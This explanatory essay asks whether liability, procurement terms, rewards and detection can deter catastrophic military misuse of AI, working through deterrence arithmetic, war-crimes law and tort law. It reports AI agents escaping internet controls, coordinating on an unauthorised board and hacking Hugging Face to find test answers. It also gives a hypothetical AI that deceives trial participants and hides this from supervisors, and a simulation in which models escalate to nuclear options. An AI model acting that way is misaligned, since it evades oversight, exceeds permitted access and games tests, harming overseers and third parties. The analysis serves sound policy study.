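# Can economic incentives and detection deter catastrophic military misuse of AI?

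## What catastrophic military misuse of AI is, and how deterrence is supposed to work

Catastrophic military misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberate or reckless use, by or for armed forces, that could cause mass death or uncontrolled escalation. Armed forces already rely on AI to pick out targets, steer drones and advise commanders, and not only in the great powers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists systems in service from developers in Turkey, Iran, Ukraine and Estonia, and from the United States, Russia and Israel.

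Criminal law and the laws of war already forbid the worst military uses of AI. Some writers on AI governance would rely less on prosecution and more on economic incentives and detection. They would make suppliers pay for damage, attach conditions to military purchases, reward people who report violations and build systems to detect them. Sceptics answer that these tools are ineffective against a government, which may be immune from lawsuits, can classify the evidence and may want military advantage whatever it costs. The two sides seem to disagree partly because they have different misusers in mind.

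### Three examples

Three hypothetical cases show the range of military misuse. In the first, a defence contractor sells an army software that finds enemy vehicles in drone video. The contract requires trials in every terrain where the army expects to fight, but the project is running late, so the managers skip the desert trials and certify the system anyway. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a targeting model trained on forest scenes can misidentify vehicles in the desert, and operators may not notice. The skipped trials were meant to catch this kind of fault. One wrong strike would be a small-scale tragedy. The danger grows if the army puts the same fault into thousands of drones, or posts an untested system on a tense border, where the software might mistake warning shots for an attack and recommend returning fire.

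In the second example, a mid-sized state buys such a system and uses it unlawfully. While besieging a city, its army sets the software to mark every adult man as a combatant and attacks targets from the resulting list. The danger is the number of targets such software can produce. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, reports in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that AI tools let the Israeli military raise the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan calls the performance of those tools unknown and hotly debated, and points out that the law weighs expected civilian deaths strike by strike, so a much longer list of lawful targets can multiply civilian deaths without any breach of the law. The state in this example has no such defence, because marking all men as combatants is plainly unlawful.

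The third example is a major power that automates part of nuclear launch. When its early-warning software classifies sensor data as a missile attack, it issues a launch order that takes effect unless an officer cancels it within four minutes. The United States and China jointly declared in 2024 that AI should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). But countries can gradually automate parts of nuclear command without giving AI that authority. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), and the United States is now modernising its whole nuclear command network. AI is central to how the Pentagon's strategy for joint command and control handles sorting and analysing incoming information, and one of the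 strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command with joint command and control (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

In the best-known near miss, a Soviet warning computer falsely reported an American missile launch in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, averted the danger by choosing not to alert his superiors. Under the four-minute rule in the example, the same choice would have launched the missiles.

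Simulations offer some evidence of how AI behaves in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as national decision-makers in scenarios involving invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what a current system would do in a command post.

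### Misuse and accident

Discussions of AI risk often divide harms into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as unethical use by people, most clearly those with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. The mid-sized state is clearly a case of misuse. The contractor fits that category poorly, because nobody there wants the drones to hit the wrong vehicles and the software behaves in an unintended way.

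Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a closely similar civilian case. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Everyday language doesn't help much in classifying such cases. In a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing.

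Whether an act counts as misuse therefore depends on the choice behind it. People misuse a system if they intend the harm or are reckless, which roughly means that they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. The contractor's managers know that they have skipped the trials. If they had run every trial and the system had then failed in conditions that nobody could have foreseen, the result would be an accident, and there would be no guilty decision for a threat to deter. The major power's case is harder to classify. Its generals are reckless if they know that the warning software raises false alarms and connect it to the launch order anyway. If they have honest grounds for trusting the software more than a frightened officer with four minutes to think, whether they are reckless is open to dispute.

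Another difficulty is that some risks are what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural. Changing one actor's behaviour leaves such a risk about the same, because the situation pushes everyone the same way. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Similarly, if two nuclear powers each automate for fear of the other, a penalty on one would not remove its fear of the other.

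### Threats, denial and detection

Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains, so it needs a particular actor with something to lose. In the first example, the actors to deter are the contractor, which can lose money and future work, the managers who signed the certificate, and perhaps the official who accepted it without the test reports. The developer, the firm that trained the underlying model, is also one of them if it knew how the contractor was cutting corners.

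The mid-sized state has a government that sets policy, commanders who carry it out, and a foreign contractor that wants to keep exporting. In the major power, nearly everything depends on the government and a small circle of officials, although they may still need outside suppliers. The distinction matters because these actors have different things to lose. A company pays a fine from its own funds, while an official could lose a career and possibly liberty. A government can often shift its losses to others. Sullivan notes that taxpayers pay for failed weapons projects, and civilians on the battlefield suffer much of the remaining harm.

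Four kinds of tool are meant to create or sharpen the prospect of loss.

- Liability makes a company pay for harm that its product causes, and so moves the cost from the victims to a party that could have prevented it.
- Procurement conditions are requirements that a government buyer sets for winning or keeping a contract, such as an independent report on the desert trials.
- Rewards go to people who expose a violation, for instance an engineer who knows that the trials never took place.
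- Detection means finding out that a prohibited act, or preparation for it, has occurred, whether through inspectors, technical monitoring or a tip.

Detection deters only if a consequence follows. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued this about nuclear treaties in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and in "After Detection—What?" a year later. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé thought even near-certain detection would fail to deter a state that expected to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. He distinguished measures that only restore the military balance from those that leave the cheater worse off than before. If the injured side only restores the balance, a cheater gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught. Iklé summarized the cheater's view as "heads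 you lose, tails we're even". He was not hopeful about harsher measures either, because the country imposing them has to pay for more defence and risk a faster arms race.

Another way to stop an act is denial, which means withholding the means or the benefit rather than threatening a penalty. Strategists often classify denial as a form of deterrence. The literature that *Beyond deterrence* (2023) reviews goes back to Glenn Snyder, who in 1961 distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, and Fujimoto and Benz likewise count it as deterrence when an attacker expects the attack to fail. It is clearer to separate denial from deterrence because they fail for different reasons. A supplier that refuses to sell the targeting system to the mid-sized state has denied it the means, and nobody has to prove anything afterwards or carry out a threat. But the refusal achieves little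 if a rival supplier will sell. The same tool can sometimes do either. A contract term against certain uses works as deterrence if the supplier threatens to cancel the contract, and as denial if the software will not run for those uses.

### Becker's calculation

The usual way to put numbers on a threat comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose essay of 1968 appears in a later collection as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. In this account a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

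p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence (including satisfactions other than money), f the monetary equivalent of the punishment, and U the value that the person attaches to each outcome. For someone who weighs every dollar alike, this comes to Y − p × f. Write B for the gain over lawful conduct and S for the sanction, and the offence stops paying when

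p × S > B.

The chance p is the product of several probabilities. Nagin makes this point about criminal justice in *Deterrence*, where an offender has to be arrested, then convicted, then sentenced, and each step has its own probability. For military AI, a useful split is detection × attribution × enforcement, meaning that someone has to find out about the act, establish who is responsible, and then impose the sanction. Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded, and if any one of them is low, p is low too.

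Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor gains $200 million by skipping the trials. (For scale, Sullivan reports that in 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, though a contract's full value is not the gain from cheating on it.) Let the chance of detection be 0.5, of attribution 0.8 and of enforcement 0.5. Then p is 0.2, and the contractor must stand to lose more than $1 billion to be deterred. An order to hand back the $200 million would be far too small, because the expected loss would be only $40 million. This illustrates Iklé's complaint about restorative measures, since a sanction equal to the gain fails to deter at any p below 1.

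Rewards for good conduct can carry part of the load. Becker notes that better income from legal activities reduces the incentive to offend. Let R be a benefit that the actor keeps by complying and loses if the sanction falls, such as a follow-on contract. The test becomes

p × (S + R) > B.

If the contractor has $600 million of future work at stake, a fine above $400 million is enough. R goes to the potential violator, unlike a reward for an informant, which works by raising the chance of detection. The timing of R also makes a large difference. p multiplies R as well as S because a violator who escapes notice keeps the follow-on contract. If the buyer pays R only after seeing the results of the desert trials, R no longer depends on p, and the test becomes p × S + R > B. An R of just over $200 million is then enough without any fine, provided that nobody can fake the results.

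Now take the mid-sized state and suppose, again with invented numbers, that its government values the gain from unlawful use at $100 billion.

| | B | Detection | Attribution | Enforcement | p | S + R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $200 million | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $1 billion |
| State, same odds | $100 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $500 billion |
| State, weak enforcement | $100 billion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 | $5 trillion |

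Five trillion dollars is more than all but a handful of economies produce in a year. Better sensors would not make the threat work, because even perfect detection and attribution raise p only to 0.05, and the state must still expect to lose more than $2 trillion to be deterred. Restoring enforcement to 0.5, with the other two chances unchanged, lowers the required loss to $500 billion, which is still enormous.

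The calculation assumes that p and S are interchangeable, so that half the probability with twice the penalty deters equally well. Becker shows that this holds only for people who are neutral about risk, and research on crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. A firm's assets also limit S, since a firm with $300 million in assets cannot pay a $1 billion award.

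The model also assumes a single rational actor. The manager who skips the trials may collect a bonus this year and leave before the shareholders bear the fine. In the mid-sized state, the people who suffer under sanctions are mostly not the ones who give the order, and it is disputed whether a government fits the model at all.

Deterrence depends on the actor's own estimate of p, the chance of punishment. Becker says the approach does not require perfect knowledge, but a commander who thinks the chance is 0.02 will act on that estimate even if the true figure is 0.2. Secrecy makes p hard for anyone to estimate well, and for the automation of nuclear launch there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

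Finally, someone has to be able to estimate the losses that are supposed to deter misuse, and this is hardest in the third example, that of the major power. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, so the major power may see a large gain in automation. It already stands to lose more from a mistaken launch than from any fine or embargo. If that risk does not stop the generals, they presumably think a mistake is very unlikely, or that their country would be less safe without the system. There may be nobody left to impose a sanction after a mistaken launch, so it would have to apply to the decision to automate, years before anything goes wrong.

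## Why some prefer economic incentives to criminal penalties

Deliberately bombing civilians is a war crime, and the people who order it can in principle go to prison for life. Those who favor relying more on economic incentives can agree that they deserve this punishment, but argue that prosecutions seldom succeed and that military AI will make successful ones even rarer.

1. A conviction requires proof, beyond reasonable doubt, that the accused had a guilty mind.
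2. Military AI spreads each decision over designers, operators and commanders, so a prosecutor may find nobody who had one.
3. Prosecution comes after the harm, which is too late in a catastrophe.
4. The state that would have to prosecute may itself be the offender.
5. Economic incentives need less proof and can take effect sooner, so they deter better.

### Guilty minds and war crimes

*Mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind, comes in degrees. A person may intend a death, know that it will follow, knowingly take a serious risk of it, or merely be careless. Most serious crimes require more than carelessness, but carelessness is often enough for a civil claim, and under strict liability the victim need not prove even that. Civil claims also have a lower standard of proof. If a court is 70% sure that a contractor hid a fault, it should acquit the contractor in a criminal case, but the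 contractor would lose a civil case, where the claim need only be more likely true than not.

War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of war. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), they include intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. For most crimes, the accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough, so the ordinary rule does not cover much of the catastrophic military misuse of AI, such as when generals risk an unintended war by connecting unreliable warning software to a nuclear launch order.

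The doctrine of command responsibility requires less. A military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The test is harder to meet for a civilian superior, such as a minister, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

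Even the lower standard has proved hard to apply. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, under this doctrine for murder, rape and pillage by his militia in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, largely because they thought the trial court had misjudged what measures he could reasonably have taken from another country.

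### Where a prosecution could fail

Suppose the mid-sized state's army has set its software to mark every adult man in a besieged city as a combatant. The software lists a baker. An analyst sees his name, address and a score of 0.91, and approves a strike after twenty seconds. A pilot bombs the building, killing the baker and nine neighbours.

The pilot believed that the target was a combatant, so he did not intend to attack a civilian. The analyst can say that she believed it too. She may have been careless, but the prosecutor has to show that she knew the score was weak evidence. An engineer at the foreign contractor built the setting that selects targets by age and sex. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is generally guilty only if they meant to facilitate it, and the engineer will say that the purpose was to fulfil a contract.

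Command responsibility, which seems the natural way to hold the general in charge liable, presupposes that subordinates committed a crime. If neither the pilot nor the analyst had a guilty mind, the defence will argue that there was no crime for the general to prevent.

Prosecutors would have the strongest case against the officer who chose the setting. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through others, even innocent others, and choosing to mark every man as a combatant is very strong evidence of intent. But the proof of that choice is a written order or an entry in a settings log, and the army holds both. If the log has disappeared and the officer says that a technician left the setting at its default, the case may fail.

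If the officer had instead set a threshold that wrongly picks out a civilian in one case out of ten, nobody would have ordered an attack on civilians. The prosecutor would have to argue about what error rate a reasonable commander would accept. Even with complete records, there might be no one with the required guilty mind.

Bechrakis calls this an accountability gap in *Code of War*, an essay on AI firms and international criminal law. Systems that select and rank targets shape the options people choose from, so the causes of an unlawful death may lie in the training data or in a design decision made years earlier. Bechrakis thinks courts could address this without wholesale reform by interpreting control, knowledge and foreseeability to cover the people who design and configure a system. That would help in cases against the officer and perhaps the engineer, but it would not supply the missing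 log.

### Who would bring the case, and when

The ICC can prosecute war crimes only if national courts are unwilling or genuinely unable to. It tries individuals, not companies or states. It has jurisdiction over crimes committed by nationals of its more than 120 member states or on their territory, and in situations that a non-member or the UN Security Council brings to it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members. If the besieged city is in a member state, the court can try the attackers whatever their nationality, but it has no police to arrest them.

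In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Putin visited Mongolia, a member of the court, the following year and was not arrested. Philippine police did arrest Rodrigo Duterte, the country's former president, in 2025, and he was soon in The Hague facing charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. Duterte was more vulnerable because he had left office and a rival was in power. Officials therefore have something to fear from criminal law, but the threat is weakest while they still control the army.

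A national government may not control every prosecutor in its country. *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker 2026) argues for criminal liability for AI firms and their managers. Baker, an economist, expects nothing useful from the US Justice Department under President Trump and hopes individual states will act instead. In April, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI linked to a university shooting (Burg 2026, *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation*). A state prosecutor would probably have less success with a case involving a secret federal drone contract.

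The complaint that prosecution comes too late is less convincing. Criminal law often punishes a dangerous act before anyone is hurt, as with drunk driving, and a legislature could make it a crime to field a targeting system without the required trials. Damages also come after the harm. The complaint is a better argument for tools that take effect beforehand, such as a payment that depends on test results.

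### The evidence on certainty and severity

Supporters of incentives and detection can also cite research on ordinary crime. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that more certain punishment deters strongly, but little evidence that more severe punishment does. Tyler's (2024) review of the psychology, *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, speed second and severity last.

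The evidence on whether harsher penalties deter crime comes largely from cases where the penalty rises abruptly. In Florida, offenders face much harsher adult courts once they turn 18, so if severity deters, offending should drop sharply then. Lee and McCrary looked for the drop in individual crime histories and found one too small to distinguish from chance. Nagin, who reviewed the study, considers it extraordinarily careful. Raphael and Ludwig likewise found no apparent effect when Richmond, Virginia, began sending felons caught with guns to federal courts, where sentences were far longer.

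California's "three strikes" law had some effect. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two convictions for serious felonies with people who had one and had stood trial for another, but had been convicted of a lesser offence. The first group faced 25 years or more for a third offence, and its arrest rate was about 20% lower. Helland and Tabarrok also found that the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

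The evidence on certainty comes mostly from changes in policing. In Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd randomly chose some of the city's worst crime spots and roughly doubled police patrols there. Calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13% relative to the other spots. In Washington, Klick and Tabarrok studied terrorism alerts, which brought perhaps 50% more police onto the streets around the National Mall for reasons unrelated to local crime. Crime fell during the alerts.

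Nagin concludes more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters crime. Almost no research addresses whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest does the same. For military AI, this supports investing in detection. It is much weaker support for the claim that civil cases deter better because they are easier to win, since a case begins only after someone has found the violation. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly by being visibly present, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little. If the same is true of contractors, an inspector at the desert trials would deter them more than a team that examines the wreckage.

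None of these studies followed companies or officials, and there are reasons to expect them to respond differently. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Falsifying a test report is much more like fraud than robbery, and street patrols don't prevent it. Nagin also suggests that people fear arrest partly because they would lose the respect of family and colleagues. A company executive has a lot of respect to lose, but an officer whose government approves of the siege may be promoted for it.

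The findings on severity are also easy to apply too broadly, because they mostly concern making long prison sentences longer. Nagin thinks deterrence rises steeply with the first increments of punishment and then levels off. If so, a modest but credible prison term might make a large difference to a commander who currently expects no punishment. The research gives little reason to prefer fines to prison for such a person.

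### The case for punishment

The main argument for criminal penalties is that punishment should do more than put a price on an act. Anyone who values the act more than the fine or damages award can pay and go ahead. This is reasonable for factory pollution, which society wants to reduce but can tolerate in some amount, but nobody wants to sell permission to massacre a city at any price. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the offender did.

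A criminal court can also do things that a financial penalty cannot. Slabe mentions ordering a company to withdraw a model, or putting it on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, interviewed in Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, would go further and dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. A company can't easily treat dissolution as a business cost. But a defence contractor knows that a government that depends on its software would be very reluctant to dissolve it.

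Criminal penalties can also reach individuals who are not affected by a fine on their company. A prosecutor could still pursue the contractor's manager after he or she moved to another firm. Slabe helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia that expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence kills someone at work. The US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior executives in 1943 and 1975 for violations their employees committed, without requiring that the executives knew about them.

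Finally, a prosecutor does not need the victim to sue. Victims may have good commercial reasons to stay quiet, as in the incident behind Slabe's proposal.

### A crime of failing to prevent AI harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models, with some safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Slabe cites an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

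According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed after some repairs. Within a week, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. The company calls the episode a "warning shot".

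Hugging Face contacted law enforcement, according to Above the Law, but it did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Criminal law was hard to apply to the case for the same reason as in the baker's death. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. US law can hold a company responsible for its employees' crimes, but an AI agent is not an employee and has no guilty mind in law. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack, either.

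Slabe's remedy is a new corporate offence. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute;
- the company developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

The company is then guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This rule is based on a British offence of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. This is in effect a crime of negligence, but Slabe makes the company prove that it was careful because the company holds the evidence.

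The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes a smaller change. He would treat a company's AI as an employee so that existing law applied. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were, and that a court would still have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of conduct. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and proposes criminal liability however careful the company was. One commenter replied that if a human employee had hacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably not have charged OpenAI either. Another answered that they could at least have charged the employee.

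At a Senate hearing in September, law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking laws, and he urged strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). The bill covers damage to computers, so it would not apply to a drone strike.

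Slabe's offence would suit the contractor in the first example better, because the prosecutor would not have to find a manager who wanted the drones to hit the wrong vehicles, and a company that skipped the desert trials could hardly prove due diligence. But the contractor developed the system and the army used it, so the statute would have to count a sale to a military customer as deployment. It would also have to distinguish unlawful deaths from those the laws of war permit, because a weapon causes serious harm even when it works properly. And a government that had pressed the contractor to hurry might prefer not to prosecute.

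Slabe concedes that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions and says the aim is to change how companies behave. The threat of prosecution could plausibly change the behaviour of a company that fears a public trial of its safeguards. But the research on certainty of punishment suggests the effect will fade if prosecutions are so rare that managers stop expecting them.

### Why incentives still need criminal law

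An experiment that Nagin reviews is directly relevant to whether fines can replace prison. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski randomly assigned people who had not paid court-imposed fines to different methods of collection. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". The fines had force because people who ignored them faced a worse penalty.

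The same is true of military contracts. Tying payment to the desert trials doesn't help if the managers invent the results. If the worst that can happen is that the company has to return the money, some managers will take the chance. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement of this kind to the federal government carries up to five years in prison.

Criminal law is also much better suited to prosecuting the false report than the strike. A manager signed the report on a known date, knowing that the trials had never happened. The prosecutor does not have to trace a death through a chain of designers, analysts and commanders or argue about acceptable error rates, and can bring the case before the drones have killed anyone. The case for economic incentives is therefore a persuasive reason to give prosecutors a smaller and easier job, but only a weak one for doing without them.

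Some economic incentives can work without legal enforcement. A buyer that withholds payment until its own inspectors have watched the trials doesn't need a court to make its threat credible. But damages, fines and compulsory insurance all depend on an authority that can seize assets from those who refuse to pay and arrest those who lie. Contractors are subject to such an authority at home, but a government that refuses to pay or falsifies its own test reports controls the police who would have to act against it.

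## Making developers and suppliers pay for harm

A court can order a contractor to pay for a wrong strike without finding that anyone had a guilty mind. Such cases fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to make up for the victim's loss. The prospect of paying also gives a firm a reason to prevent the harm. People a drone might hit by mistake have no part in its sale, so the price the army pays doesn't reflect the danger to them. Shifting liability to the firm makes that danger a financial cost to the firm.

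Liability appeals to people who dislike detailed regulation because it doesn't require the government to know how to make a system safe. The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A bill in Congress would class AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers that publish their safety documents from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass.

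### Negligence and strict liability

Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of reasonable care, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it averts. Suppose the desert trials would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a wrong strike from 30% to 10%, and such a strike does $50 million of harm. The trials would avert $10 million of harm on average, so skipping them was unreasonable.

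Negligence law works less well when nobody knows how to make a system safe. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks how carefully the driver drove, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would look for a known safeguard that the firm left out, but probably not ask whether the firm should have built the system at all.

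Strict liability closes this gap by making people pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose dynamite hits you with rubble and one whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The rule applies to activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when done carefully. It goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably meet the danger test, but that courts may be reluctant to apply the rule to those in common use. A targeting system that only armies own should count as uncommon more easily than a chatbot. But Weil thinks judges will find it strange to treat any kind of software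 development like blasting, and would prefer legislatures to settle the matter.

Suits over defective products are a weaker alternative than they sound. This liability is also called strict, but a claim about a bad design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, so it fails if nobody knows of a safer design.

There are two main arguments for true strict liability. Weil argues that a firm that pays only for carelessness has no reason to look for safeguards beyond the established ones, whereas a firm that pays for all the harm will look for new ones, or wait until they exist. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation that has drafted a model bill for catastrophic harms, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when information about design and safety choices is held inside a few developers' labs. The usual objection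 is that strict liability will hinder innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that a government wanting more innovation can subsidise it directly.

### Who pays for a customer's misuse?

Strict liability still leaves open who should pay when a customer misuses a product. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, would usually make the producer pay, even if the misuse was deliberate. He gives the example of an American bomber whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they landed, because the gear lever sat next to an identical one for the flaps. Blaming the pilots didn't help, but attaching a small rubber wheel to the lever did. Wentworth argues that when enough people use a product, some of them will be careless or malicious, and only the producer can do much to reduce the total harm.

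Unlike a ban, liability lets a harmful activity continue if it is worth more than the damage it causes. A railway that has to pay for crops burned by its sparks, for example, can raise its fares and keep running. According to the Coase theorem, it might not even matter whether the railway or the farmer is liable, because if bargaining cost nothing, they would agree on the cheapest precaution either way. In practice bargaining costs a lot, so Wentworth would place liability directly on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The main historical example is workers' compensation. Once employers had to pay for nearly all injuries at work, they began to fit safety devices to machines, and accident rates fell.

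Critics object that making suppliers pay for harm ignores the customer's own choice, as when someone uses a knife to stab a person. The objection is strongest when the customer is malicious, because a malicious customer will look for a way around any safeguard and could avoid the harm at no cost by not causing it. So by Wentworth's own rule, the culprit should often pay. Wentworth answers that culprits may do far more harm than they can ever pay for, so gun sellers should know their customers and insure the public against the harm they do.

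This argument fits some military cases better than others. An analyst who approves a strike after twenty seconds is a lot like the pilot reaching for the wrong lever, and the supplier could redesign the screen. But when the mid-sized state marks every adult man as a combatant, it is carrying out a policy, and a single large customer with its own lawyers is hardly an inattentive user. Unlike most gunmen, the state could afford to pay its victims, but courts will seldom hear a claim against it. If victims can sue only the supplier, the supplier pays for a decision it may have had little power to prevent.

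Weil is more cautious than Wentworth about misuse. Weil helped write bills in New York and Rhode Island that would make a developer strictly liable if its AI does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The bills apply only if neither the user nor any firm between the developer and the user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it, so they would add no liability for the list of men. In cases of misuse, Weil would hold a developer liable if it left out a reasonable safeguard, or if the benefits of releasing the system did not justify the danger.

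### When the harm is too large to pay for

Ordinary damages stop deterring further harm once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Suppose a contractor has $300 million in assets and no insurance. It loses the same $300 million whether its drones burn down a $1 billion refinery or start a war that does $10 trillion in damage, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent the war than to prevent an equally likely fire. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, and its victims bear the rest of the cost.

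Much larger firms have the same problem. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) illustrates the scale of possible losses with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which may have cost the United States $16 trillion. Insurance doesn't help much with losses that large. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that policies currently tend to top out at around $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths if each life is valued at roughly $10 million, the figure US regulators use. After a nuclear war, there may also be no court left to award damages.

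### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making firms pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the firm took.

The main illustration is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

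The same reasoning can be applied to a military system, again with invented numbers. Suppose that a firm's command software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a war that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost is

$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million.

The firm could never pay for the war itself, so near misses have to carry the whole amount. If a near miss with compensable harm has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the punitive damages for each one must be

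$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion.

The firm then pays $100 million on average, the same as the expected cost of the war. By this logic, the $2 billion award in the clinical trial is large enough only if a near miss was certain to happen. If near misses are rare, the award for each one has to be larger.

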